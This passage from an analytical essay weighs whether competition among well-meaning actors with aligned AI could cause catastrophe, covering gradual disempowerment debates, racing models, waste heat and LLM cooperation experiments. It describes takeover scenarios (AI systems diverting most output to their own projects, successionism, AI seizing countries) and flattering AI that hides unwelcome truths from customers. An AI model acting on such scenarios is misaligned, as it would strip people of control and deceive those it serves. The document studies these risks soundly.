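It also assumes that everyone earns the same return, and a difference in returns matters more than a small difference in saving. If everyone saved the same fraction but others earned 10 percent a year while the owner earned 8, the owner would keep only about 16 percent of the original share after the same growth. Christiano asked Critch why companies that ignored human values would have any such advantage. Critch replied that people who wanted influence would often invest in the most ruthless firms or copy them, and that such firms could cooperate easily because they all wanted the same simple thing. Christiano did not see why they would cooperate.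 An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, so selection would favour firms that looked after their own profits. Critch never gave a concrete example that met this objection.

The calculation's largest omissions are political. Christiano said that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that war and expropriation cause even greater losses. A single government seizure of half the owner's wealth would cost the owner more than the whole 10,000-fold expansion would. He thought competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights, a race to claim resources in space, or war between blocs that saved at different rates. The calculation is therefore a good reason to doubt that markets alone would squeeze people out, as long as someone enforces their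 property rights.

### Everyone, or everyone without capital?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) objects to Kulveit and colleagues mainly on the grounds that, although people would stop earning wages, they would still own the companies and machines and receive the income. If AI systems earned wages, they might have little left to save, because companies could add more computers until wages fell to the cost of running the AI. If they did earn more, governments could tax the surplus at over 50 percent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly assumes in its economic model that AI works like a labourer but that people can own and accumulate it like any other capital.

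Davidson thinks people with money would also keep much of their cultural influence, because they would choose what to watch and read. AI might exploit some people's weaknesses, but those people would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Officials would keep their formal power over the state. He therefore concludes that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave a small group of people in control.

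Davidson finds it plausible that markets and culture could strip most people of influence while those who own capital or control AI remain powerful, without anyone plotting to seize power. He doesn't think this would be harmless, but he doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control is not always zero-sum, and that several parties can lose it at once. Asking who would gain control is therefore not enough to rule out everyone losing it. This doesn't refute Davidson's argument, which is about who owns the capital.

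An economy run for a small group of owners could meet all the conditions of the competition-only test. Each owner might just be keeping up with the others, and the AI systems might serve them perfectly. It is harder to say whether this would be a catastrophe, because some people would still control the future and the outcome would have to be bad for another reason. It would qualify if 100 million people starved because they owned nothing. But the owners could prevent this at very little cost, and if they chose not to, it would be hard to say they meant no harm. The outcome meets the test's conditions most easily if the owners feed everyone else but otherwise ignore them. People would disagree about whether permanently excluding billions is as bad as 100 million deaths.

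Some people would dispute that a peaceful loss of influence is bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), notes that the aristocracy lost much of its power because of the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost their power to other humans.

Davidson also argues that a gradual process leaves time to understand the problem and respond. That may be too optimistic about the economy. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms can replace their workers gradually, but firms can also disappear abruptly. If the economy has already split into firms that use only people and firms that use only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human firms. Unemployment might rise slowly and then jump. People would still have their votes and investments, but they would have less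 warning than a gradual process would give them.

### Davidson's case against his own view

Davidson then tried to construct the most convincing story he could in which everyone loses. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI products for customers. People deploy AI systems that do not seek power but spend resources on worthless projects of their own, because each user still gains an advantage over other people. To justify this, some people adopt successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity, and others stop caring what happens in 20 years. The people who could stop it are too numerous and too suspicious of one another to agree, and since they don't expect to die, they have little selfish reason to try. Eventually more than 99 percent of the AI systems' output goes to the systems' own projects. Davidson considers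 this story coherent, but it fails the test because it depends on misaligned systems.

He also tried to make the argument work in a world where researchers have solved alignment. Here, companies know how to build truthful AI but stop selling AI that is truthful about certain topics, because honest answers make the companies look bad and customers prefer to hear that they and their political allies are right. The companies don't want to admit this, so even their own staff end up without truthful AI. Governments choose systems that justify their competitive policies. When a disaster approaches, the AI doesn't warn anyone. A minority of people might still want the truth, and they could invest their money to keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share would be under 1 percent, and everyone else would outvote them.

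Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still did not consider it a large threat. AI has to be accurate wherever people can check it, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees would have strong reasons to want the truth, and companies could use truthful models internally even if they didn't sell them.

This version comes much closer to passing. Nobody in it wants a disaster, and competition for customers explains why companies drop the honest product. But whether the AI is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. If the operator is the company, a flattering AI does what its operator intends. If the operator is the customer, the AI gives people what they like today and hides something they would desperately want to know. Christiano would probably call that misalignment, since it is another way of keeping someone happy while drifting from what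 they really want. The scenario therefore passes only on the lenient reading, in which the operator is the company.

### Ownership without control

Replying to Davidson in the comments, Kulveit rejected the choice between misalignment and concentrated power. He thinks the danger remains if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agreed that the danger would disappear if "aligned" meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

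His answer to the point about ownership is that property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people can own things in name only. Medieval kings could largely control and spend the taxes collected for them. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has no real say over the money. People might come to own the income of a machine economy in much the same way. Duvenaud prefers the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but missed most of the new wealth from industry. He admitted to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" of how people would fail to keep even a small income, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the argument.

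Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power gently. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this history. The closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries, after which others surrendered. The commenter thought persuasion also played a part, since the French court read Voltaire and some aristocrats came to believe in reform. AI writers might likewise persuade people to give up power. But few writers as witty as Voltaire defended the aristocracy, whereas people who wanted to keep control could pay for AI writers to defend them. Even if they funded only 1 percent of AI content, it might be about as engaging as the rest.

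Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on it completely. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer, and it identifies a weakness in the savings calculation. Today people can recover from a seizure of their property because somebody still wants their labour, but after full automation the loss from a single seizure could be permanent.

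The same reply argued that ordinary people might not get the best returns, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of that is out of date, since the Associated Press reported Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. Another commenter objected, more convincingly, that the same rules would probably keep most AI systems from investing too. Unequal access would then make some people much richer than others, which is the concentration of power Davidson described.

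Kulveit's strongest point is that a few dozen people probably do not really control a large state or corporation, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the state as a whole, officials might approve decisions that they no longer understood or influenced. If the systems were loyal to the president instead, the country would become a personal dictatorship, which both citizens and officials would fight. Davidson replied that officials could see the problem coming and change the AI's goals, and that an AI loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

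An AI that faithfully serves an institution meets the condition that every system does what its operator intends, if an institution can be an operator. The fault would then lie in the institution, which drifts away from the people it is supposed to serve. This is the best candidate for a loss of control without misalignment, but Kulveit's replies do not explain how the drift would continue until even the people with formal authority could no longer reverse it. Competition might be the reason, if every attempt to restore human control made a country weaker than its rivals.

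Another co-author tried to explain why powerful people might let this happen. Someone could accept a deal such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over everything they own. Each person who accepts makes it harder for others to refuse, because those who refuse lose the power they need to protect their own long-term plans. Rivals could agree to stop, but they would have to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way to do that. Davidson thought the story still involved misalignment, since people could instead hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that people sometimes face bad trade-offs and choose the short-term benefit. But he worried more that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, which would give rivals the familiar reason to cut corners. The hundred-year deal doesn't depend on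 that difference in performance, and the AI would not have to deceive anyone, because the people who accepted the deal would know what they were giving away.

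## Could well-meaning actors knowingly accept too much risk or damage?

The people who accept the hundred-year deal know what they are giving away. Governments could also knowingly accept a much worse danger because they fear losing to a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which a new use of AI carries a 10 percent chance of human extinction, but doing without it means a 99 percent chance of defeat in war. Leaders who think their country's existence is at stake might rationally accept that risk of extinction.

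### How bad would defeat have to be?

Let survival with victory be worth 1, extinction 0, and defeat some number d in between. Suppose the leaders are sure to win if they use the AI and humanity survives. Using it is then worth 0.9. Doing without it is worth 0.99d + 0.01, because they would still have a 1 percent chance of winning. They do better by gambling if

0.9 > 0.99d + 0.01

which is true whenever d is below about 0.90. So they don't have to think defeat is nearly as bad as extinction. It is enough to think it about a tenth as bad.

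Ordinary citizens might put d higher than their leaders do. Japan and Germany were completely defeated in the Second World War, yet within a generation most Japanese and West Germans lived in prosperous democracies, while several of the leaders who took them to war were hanged. People in neutral countries may hardly care who wins, so they would bear the risk for almost no benefit. In a world of 8 billion people, a 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

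The choice looks worse if both sides face it. Suppose two evenly matched countries each value defeat at 0.5. If neither uses the AI, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.75. A country that uses it alone gets about 0.90, and its rival gets about 0.45. If both use it and their risks are independent, humanity has an 81 percent chance of surviving and each country can expect about 0.61. Each does better by using the AI whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.61 instead of 0.75. An agreement that both could trust would prevent this, so competition is responsible.

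Leaders may also face the same choice repeatedly. Humanity would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten such gambles. A country that valued defeat at 0.5 would accept any one of them, but if it knew from the start that at least seven were coming, it would do better to concede at once, because the chance of surviving seven is 48 percent. Leaders who face the gambles one at a time, each in a new crisis, may never make that comparison.

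Some evidence suggests that governments tolerate such odds. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That estimate was for war, not extinction, and experts disagree about how close the superpowers came. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom mentions one calculation that they had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War, but also scholars who think the risk was always very low. Leaders may not even know how much risk they are taking. During the crisis, a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, and the incident stayed secret for decades.

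Honest AI advisers could give leaders better estimates of the odds, but the leaders would still have to decide how bad defeat would be. Shulman, who doubted that loyal systems would blunder into a war, accepted that the United States and China could still ruin the world "by knowingly taking gargantuan risks", even with loyal advisers, but thought this unlikely.

### What are the leaders gambling on?

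Hendrycks and colleagues offer two versions of the 10 percent risk, one of which is the chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons. That version fails the competition-only test, because a system that escapes its operators is not doing what they intend, even if they knew it might escape. Bostrom's example of a knowing gamble on AI, in which a leading developer must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone willing to take greater risks, fails for the same reason.

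In the other version, leaders use AI to automate research on biological weapons, and the 10 percent is the chance that a deadly pathogen leaks. The AI may do exactly what the researchers ask and design the pathogen, which then escapes through a faulty air filter or a torn glove. A better AI would not necessarily help, since it might design something even more dangerous. If the AI also ran the laboratory and mishandled a sample, the leak would count as an AI mistake, and the scenario would no longer work as an example.

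A leak could be large enough to cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron coronavirus variant infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk does not normally spread from person to person, but an engineered virus might.

It is hard to say that people who build biological weapons mean no harm, even if they hope never to use them. A country might instead want vaccines against pathogens it believes its rival is making. Developing the vaccines can require making the same pathogens, which can leak in the same way. The scenario meets all the test's conditions if fear of the rival led the country to do work it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. It does not if the laboratory would have done the same work anyway to prepare for natural pandemics.

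Hendrycks and colleagues also describe reckless decisions that have little to do with rivalry. A research team might publish an AI model that is good at biology because it could save lives, even though someone else could use it to make a weapon. If many teams could publish such a model, the least cautious one decides for everybody. This scenario is not an example of a race causing catastrophe without misuse, because the disaster requires a person who wants to use the weapon, and the team may be acting out of optimism rather than fear of falling behind.

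### An experiment that might end the world

The clearest example comes from nuclear weapons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory building the bomb, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first test, in 1945, confirmed them. But physicists' calculations about bombs were sometimes wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test in 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

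Bostrom asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project's calculations had shown a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and resolving the question would have taken ten more years. The scientists would presumably have wanted everybody to wait. But they feared that Germany was building a bomb too and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 percent risk, so they might have gone ahead. However, Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and the danger may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. The scientists might therefore have risked igniting the atmosphere because they overestimated Hitler's interest in the bomb.

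This scenario fits the test well because nobody wants the disaster and no machine has to malfunction. Bostrom classes the disaster as accidental if the scientists would have gone ahead even without a rival because they thought the benefits were worth the risk, but he blames the failure to coordinate if they went ahead only because they could not trust the other side to wait.

AI could make such cases more common by speeding up research. If each of 1,000 new experiments had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a global disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10 percent. However, nobody has identified a physics experiment with a risk anywhere near 1 percent. Bostrom considers particle accelerator disasters extremely unlikely and worries more about a hidden error in the analysis. An honest AI that found such errors would reduce the danger. Competition alone could cause a catastrophe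 in this way, but only if such a dangerous experiment exists, and it may not.

### Bostrom's two kinds of bad incentive

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing one would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world became much better at policing individuals and getting states to cooperate. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15 percent of the world's population or halving the world's economic output for more than a decade. Fifteen percent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people, so his threshold for deaths is higher than 100 million.

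Some black balls would simply make mass murder easy, as if anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Those disasters need a murderer. Two other kinds work through the incentives of more ordinary people:

- In a type 2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have reasons to do it. Bostrom's main example is a nuclear first strike that looks safe, and he also puts the 1 percent gamble on the atmosphere here.
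- In a type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a world in which greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C.

A type 2b disaster, in which many people's actions combine to devastate civilisation, doesn't require much greed. Bostrom guesses that half the world might take such an action to save less than 1 percent of their income. Making people twice as altruistic would help only if the saving happened to be between 1 and 2 percent.

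Real climate change shows how strong this mechanism is. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) found that greenhouse gas emissions were at a record high over the decade to 2024, although governments had long known about the problem. The Montreal Protocol shows how people can weaken the mechanism. Under that treaty, emissions of the gases that damage the ozone layer have fallen substantially since the 1990s. Agreement was much easier to reach because substitutes were fairly cheap and few companies made the gases.

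### Heat from a growing machine economy

An economy run by AI and robots could do a different kind of damage by heating the Earth as a side effect. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that this heat now adds about 0.04 watts to every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is negligible, but it would grow with energy use.

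The world used energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts in 2025. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026), which reports International Energy Agency figures, gives the year's total as 655 exajoules, or 21 terawatts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives just over 600 exajoules, or 19 terawatts. Six doublings would raise the rate from 20 to 1,280 terawatts, which is 2.5 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres.

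Forster and colleagues estimate that the warming effect of human activity since 1750 was 3.1 watts per square metre in 2025 (range 2.35 to 3.83). People had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C by then. Six doublings would add an effect equal to about four-fifths of today's human-caused effect, even if none of the energy came from burning carbon. The next few doublings would be far worse. The last column uses Balbi and Lingam's simple formula, in which a planet warms until it radiates away the extra heat.

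| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 0.8 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 1.5 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 3.0 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 5.9 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 11.5 °C |

These temperature estimates are probably too low, because the formula leaves out atmospheric changes that would add to the warming, such as more water vapour. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Nine or ten doublings would be enough for a catastrophe.

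The amount of heat added depends heavily on the type of energy. Fossil fuels and nuclear power release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so the table applies to them. Fossil fuels also emit carbon dioxide, which currently does far more harm than the heat. They supplied 86.2 percent of the world's energy in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy*. Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat directly. Solar panels on the ground add some, because they absorb sunlight that the Earth would have reflected into space. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly dark panel adds 0.3 units of heat for every unit of sunlight it captures, although real panels turn only part of that sunlight into electricity. Solar power collected in space would heat the Earth only if it were sent down to the surface.

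At last year's growth rate of 1.3 percent, six doublings would take more than 300 years. A fully automated economy might complete them much sooner. In an interview published by Forethought, a research organisation, Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving estimated that if labour were free, a self-replicating economy could double roughly every year, even with heavy regulation. If energy use kept pace, it would reach 2.5 watts in about six years and 20 watts in about nine. The world economy has never grown close to that fast, and the estimate assumes that machines do all the work.

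Binder also argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slow growth. A simple example shows how this can depend on the number of competitors. Suppose another doubling would bring the world benefits worth 50 and damage worth 200, with the damage spread evenly over everyone. If ten equal blocs each decide whether to grow, a bloc gains 5 from its own growth and causes damage of 20, but suffers only 2 of that itself. All ten grow, and each ends up 15 worse off. If there are only two blocs, each would gain 25 from growing and suffer 50 of the damage it caused, so neither grows. With these numbers, each bloc does better by not growing if there are fewer than four blocs.

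This is somewhat reassuring, because a few governments would probably control most of a machine economy. But the example counts only the ordinary benefits of growth. If a bloc that stopped growing would soon be too weak to defend itself, even two blocs might keep growing, for the same reason that the military leaders gamble. An agreement to limit growth would be easier to check than one about AI research, because thousands of terawatts are hard to hide. Moving industry into space, or limiting how much heat each country releases, could also prevent the damage without ending growth. Unlike the companies in the Production Web that use up the oxygen, everyone here could be using loyal AI that measures the damage accurately. The disaster would happen only if they failed to agree on one of these remedies.

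### Does someone who risks everyone's life mean well?

All these scenarios require people to accept a danger on behalf of others who have no say. This is reckless but not malicious, since the leaders, scientists and factory owners would all prefer the disaster not to happen. They would also suffer from it themselves, unlike a company that dumps waste in somebody else's river. The scenarios therefore fit a loose reading of "no actor means harm".

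A stricter test of good intentions is whether the gamble would still make sense to someone who cared equally about everyone. Some gambles might pass. Suppose a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have halved the value of humanity's future. A test with a 1 percent chance of ending the world would then be worth the risk if it made that monopoly less likely by more than about 2 percentage points. A leader who risks extinction to avoid losing a province could not defend the choice this way. Even if that leader feels no hatred, it is strange to call them well-meaning when they would impose such a risk for such a small gain.

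Work begun out of fear of a rival can also continue after the rival is defeated. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but kept working after Germany's defeat. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. If the calculations had shown a 1 percent risk, the scientists would have been taking it after the threat used to justify it was gone.

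Waste heat is different because the damage would be a known result of growth, not just a risk. Few people would say that a driver means to harm the climate, since one car makes almost no difference. It is harder to excuse a government that knows its next doubling will kill millions. Actors are therefore most believably well-meaning when they are many and small, which is also when they would find it hardest to reach an agreement. A few large blocs could stop the damage more easily, so if they didn't, it would be much harder to believe that they meant no harm.

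## Would people with honest AI advisers see the disaster coming and stop it?

In most of the scenarios that pass or nearly pass the competition-only test, capable people end up in a disaster that a clever and loyal AI assistant could have warned them about. If researchers had solved alignment, such assistants would exist, and the people in charge could ask them what was about to happen. This objection is harder to answer than the objections to particular scenarios because it applies to nearly all of them.

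### A handful of well-advised governments

Shulman argued to Critch in 2021 that an AI adviser loyal enough not to lie about an approaching extermination would warn its government, and that the governments that matter are few and rich. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of a little over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated.

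The superpowers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. They could agree to slow AI down, accept large sacrifices to do it, and still be ahead of everyone smaller. Shulman thinks they would want to, because their leaders would be warned that they themselves were going to die. He compares this motive to the one that has kept nuclear powers from destroying each other, and contrasts it with the altruism that climate policy requires. He allows for one exception: AI might let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can block them.

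Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar case about gradual disempowerment in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*. He wants everyone to have an AI representative that invests their money, pursues their interests and warns them of trouble, for instance when shareholders are losing control of a company or voters are losing control of a democracy. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it happened early enough. He would also require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that other firms could compete to offer models loyal to the user.

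Greenblatt's argument depends on very little cooperation. He expects shareholders, board members and officials to ask an AI whether a proposed change would cause them to lose power, and to vote against it if the answer is yes. He concedes that problems people can solve only by coordinating might be different.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the coordination would be fairly easy too, because few people would have to agree, AI could help them, and they would be playing a repeated game, in which each side can punish the other later. For example, in the first table in this reference, mutual restraint gives each side 3, mutual racing gives each 2, and a side that races alone gets 4. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A side that breaks the truce gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. If the chance of another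 round is always w, a side can expect w/(1 − w) later rounds, so it does at least as well by keeping the truce as long as w is at least a half.

However, a side that expects its next step to bring a decisive advantage does not expect later rounds in which it could be punished. Davidson's argument therefore applies better to a slow economic contest than to a sprint to AGI.

### When a warning is enough

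A warning prevents a disaster only if the people who hear it would then rather stop. In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries that value defeat at 0.5, each does better by using an AI with a 10 percent risk of extinction, and honest advisers would say so. The advice changes if the risk is higher:

| Chance of extinction from each country's use | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival uses the AI |
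|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use it | Use it |
| 28% | Hold back | Use it |
| 40% | Hold back | Hold back |

Above about 33 percent, each country should hold back even if its rival does not, so a believable warning is enough. Between about 25 and 33 percent, a country should hold back if it is confident that the other will, and advisers on both sides could help build that confidence. Below 25 percent, the countries need an agreement that binds both.

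Shulman's argument is therefore a strong objection to the ending of the Production Web, where everybody dies. It is a much weaker objection to a gamble at odds of one in ten, because the advisers would only confirm what the leaders already knew.

### Noticing in time

Critch was not persuaded, and put the chance at 10 percent or more that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity went extinct against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 percent at most. In his account, a group within one culture starts to favour efficiency over human values, but the change is too subtle to make the leaders of both sides meet and stop it. The first culture becomes more productive and begins to threaten its rival. By then, the first culture's leaders can't rein in the group that made them strong, so the rival copies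 the first culture.

Shulman replied that such stories were really hard to make happen without an extreme failure of alignment, for governments as well as companies. An adviser that can forecast extinction should also notice a subtle change long before people do. But for the leaders in Critch's stories, stopping early still means giving up an advantage while the danger looks remote.

One of Greenblatt's critics made the same point with a contest between two teams of people and AIs. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same but insists that its people stay in charge. Only the stronger team survives, so the critic expects Team A to win, but with its people no longer in control.

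Greenblatt answered that B's condition barely handicaps it if alignment works. B's AI can gather power exactly as A's does and still obey its owners about how to use that power in the long run, so B should win almost half the time. B is badly handicapped only if it must stop to solve alignment first. Greenblatt supposed that B starts between three months behind and three months ahead, with every gap equally likely, and that a month of extra safety work gives it an even chance of success. If B spends that month, it stays ahead in a third of cases and succeeds in half of those, so its chance of winning falls from one half to one sixth. That handicap comes from unsolved alignment, so it is not evidence that competition alone is dangerous.

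The critic also thought that a team that paused so people could make informed decisions would lose to one that could simulate their meeting in seconds. This is a fair worry about routine decisions, but the people in Greenblatt's argument don't have to approve each decision. They only have to ask now and then whether they are about to lose control, and an hour a month on that question would hardly slow anyone down.

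### Whose adviser is better?

Kulveit (2025), who led the gradual disempowerment paper, doubts in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that personal AI advisers would be enough. Companies and states would presumably have AI representatives too, since companies build the AI, and theirs would probably be more powerful. Someone who sues a large company today can still outwit it, because both sides rely on human brains. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to the best model a corporation can buy.

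Even if all the models were equally good, a company's AIs could share information and plans seamlessly, while individuals' AIs would serve people who want different things. Kulveit thinks that personal AI representatives would help a little, but that people would also need a state committed to protecting their power.

An Anthropic experiment gives some evidence for the first part of this argument. In December 2025 the company ran a marketplace in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment that Anthropic kept secret from the participants, some people had the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports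 that the people with the better model got better deals and that the others did not notice they were losing out. This counts somewhat against Greenblatt's argument, in which AI representatives are supposed to warn people when they are losing.

Other results are mixed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the same model got better prices as both buyers and sellers, although the choice of model mattered much more for sellers. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 as a buyer gave sellers a larger share of the gains than weaker buyers did. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that weaker agents seem to lose predictably, but notes that online platforms already have great power over their users and that agents could reduce it.

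Commenters on Greenblatt's post raised problems that a better model would not solve. One asked what an AI representative could do for a worker whom robots had completely outclassed and who had nothing to bargain with. The same commenter expected those in power to capture any public scheme that gave everyone a loyal AI, since it would threaten them more than anything else. Another replied that "those in power" are many groups with different aims, some of which would defend the scheme.

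Kulveit's argument is a strong reply to Greenblatt's hopes for ordinary people but a weak one to Shulman and Davidson. If the people who already have the most money and power also have the best advisers, they are the least likely to be taken by surprise, so the likely result is power concentration rather than a disaster that nobody wanted.

### Would smarter diplomats agree more easily?

To show that everyone could lose, critics have to explain why well-advised leaders would fail to make a deal. One co-author on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues said the crux is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race. Or the more sophisticated ones might rush to commit themselves before the others could, and the less sophisticated ones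 might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of eventually losing power. He said he was not certain of the answer.

Davidson gives a reason why even very capable diplomats might fail to reach an agreement. To check that country 2's AI will keep a promise, country 1's AI would have to inspect all of that system's code and training data. Country 2 won't allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on what it learned to country 1. The inspector would first have to prove its own trustworthiness, which it can't do without a similar inspection. Davidson adds that the strongest commitments might require both countries to hand their military power to AI, which they would be wary of doing.

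This is the same commitment problem, and intelligence alone doesn't remove it. More capable AI might still find a way around it, for example by designing an inspector that both sides build together and that reports only "yes" or "no".

### What language models do in cooperation games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six of today's models would cooperate in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models scored best.

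| Arrangement | Mixed group of models | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, who can see past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Without any arrangement, the recent models all defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time. With the right arrangement, competition between models favoured cooperation. This is encouraging for Davidson and Shulman, but the experimenters enforced the contracts and the mediator's decisions, and no one can do that for two nuclear powers. Repeated play is closer to their situation because it needs no enforcer. The chance of another round in the experiment was 80 percent, well above the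 50 percent needed to make cooperation worthwhile in the repeated race, but a mixed group of models still lost about 40 percent of the possible gain.

Some economists hope that AI agents will make agreements so easy to negotiate that people could have tailored deals for almost everything, an idea that *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) calls a "Coasean Singularity". In its benchmark, agents negotiate contracts in forms that range from ordinary language to code. Code can enforce a payment between two companies, but it can't stop a country from deploying its army.

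It is unclear whether more capable models cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length contributed less to a common fund than ordinary models did. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), some models withheld help they could have given at no loss to themselves. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market. Longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), a small OpenAI model cooperated in 87 percent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown no history and 25 percent when shown 80 past rounds, though two other models cooperated almost every time.

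*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the adviser argument, because its players know how likely a disaster is. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool holds less than 120 at the end, a catastrophe may destroy everything they kept. The group does best by contributing nothing when the chance of catastrophe is below 50 percent, and exactly 120 when it is above 50 percent.

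Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk from 10 to 100 percent. All but one also paid when the risk was zero and paying helped nobody. In an earlier experiment with people, half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. The models looked more cooperative than people, but they mostly did not respond to the risk.

Three of the models mostly answered correctly at low and high risk when asked separately which strategy would earn more on average, but they kept paying the same amount. This matters for the objection because the models were better at giving the right answer, which is all an adviser has to do, than at using it, as an AI that acts for its owner must.

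One unreliable partner could also ruin an agreement that left no margin for a shortfall. Groups of six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one copy with Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that had been contributing slightly more than needed could still reach the target with the same partner.

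The studies used small, cheap models playing for points, with ten games per condition. They show that cooperation between AI agents depends heavily on the rules, the model and the partner, but they can't show whether a much more capable adviser could persuade a president to sign a treaty.

### Nuclear weapons, ozone and the climate

Nobody can test this directly, so both sides argue from history. Shulman cites nuclear restraint, and his critics cite climate change, where reliable warnings have not been enough. Governments did act on a warning about the ozone layer when they adopted the Montreal Protocol.

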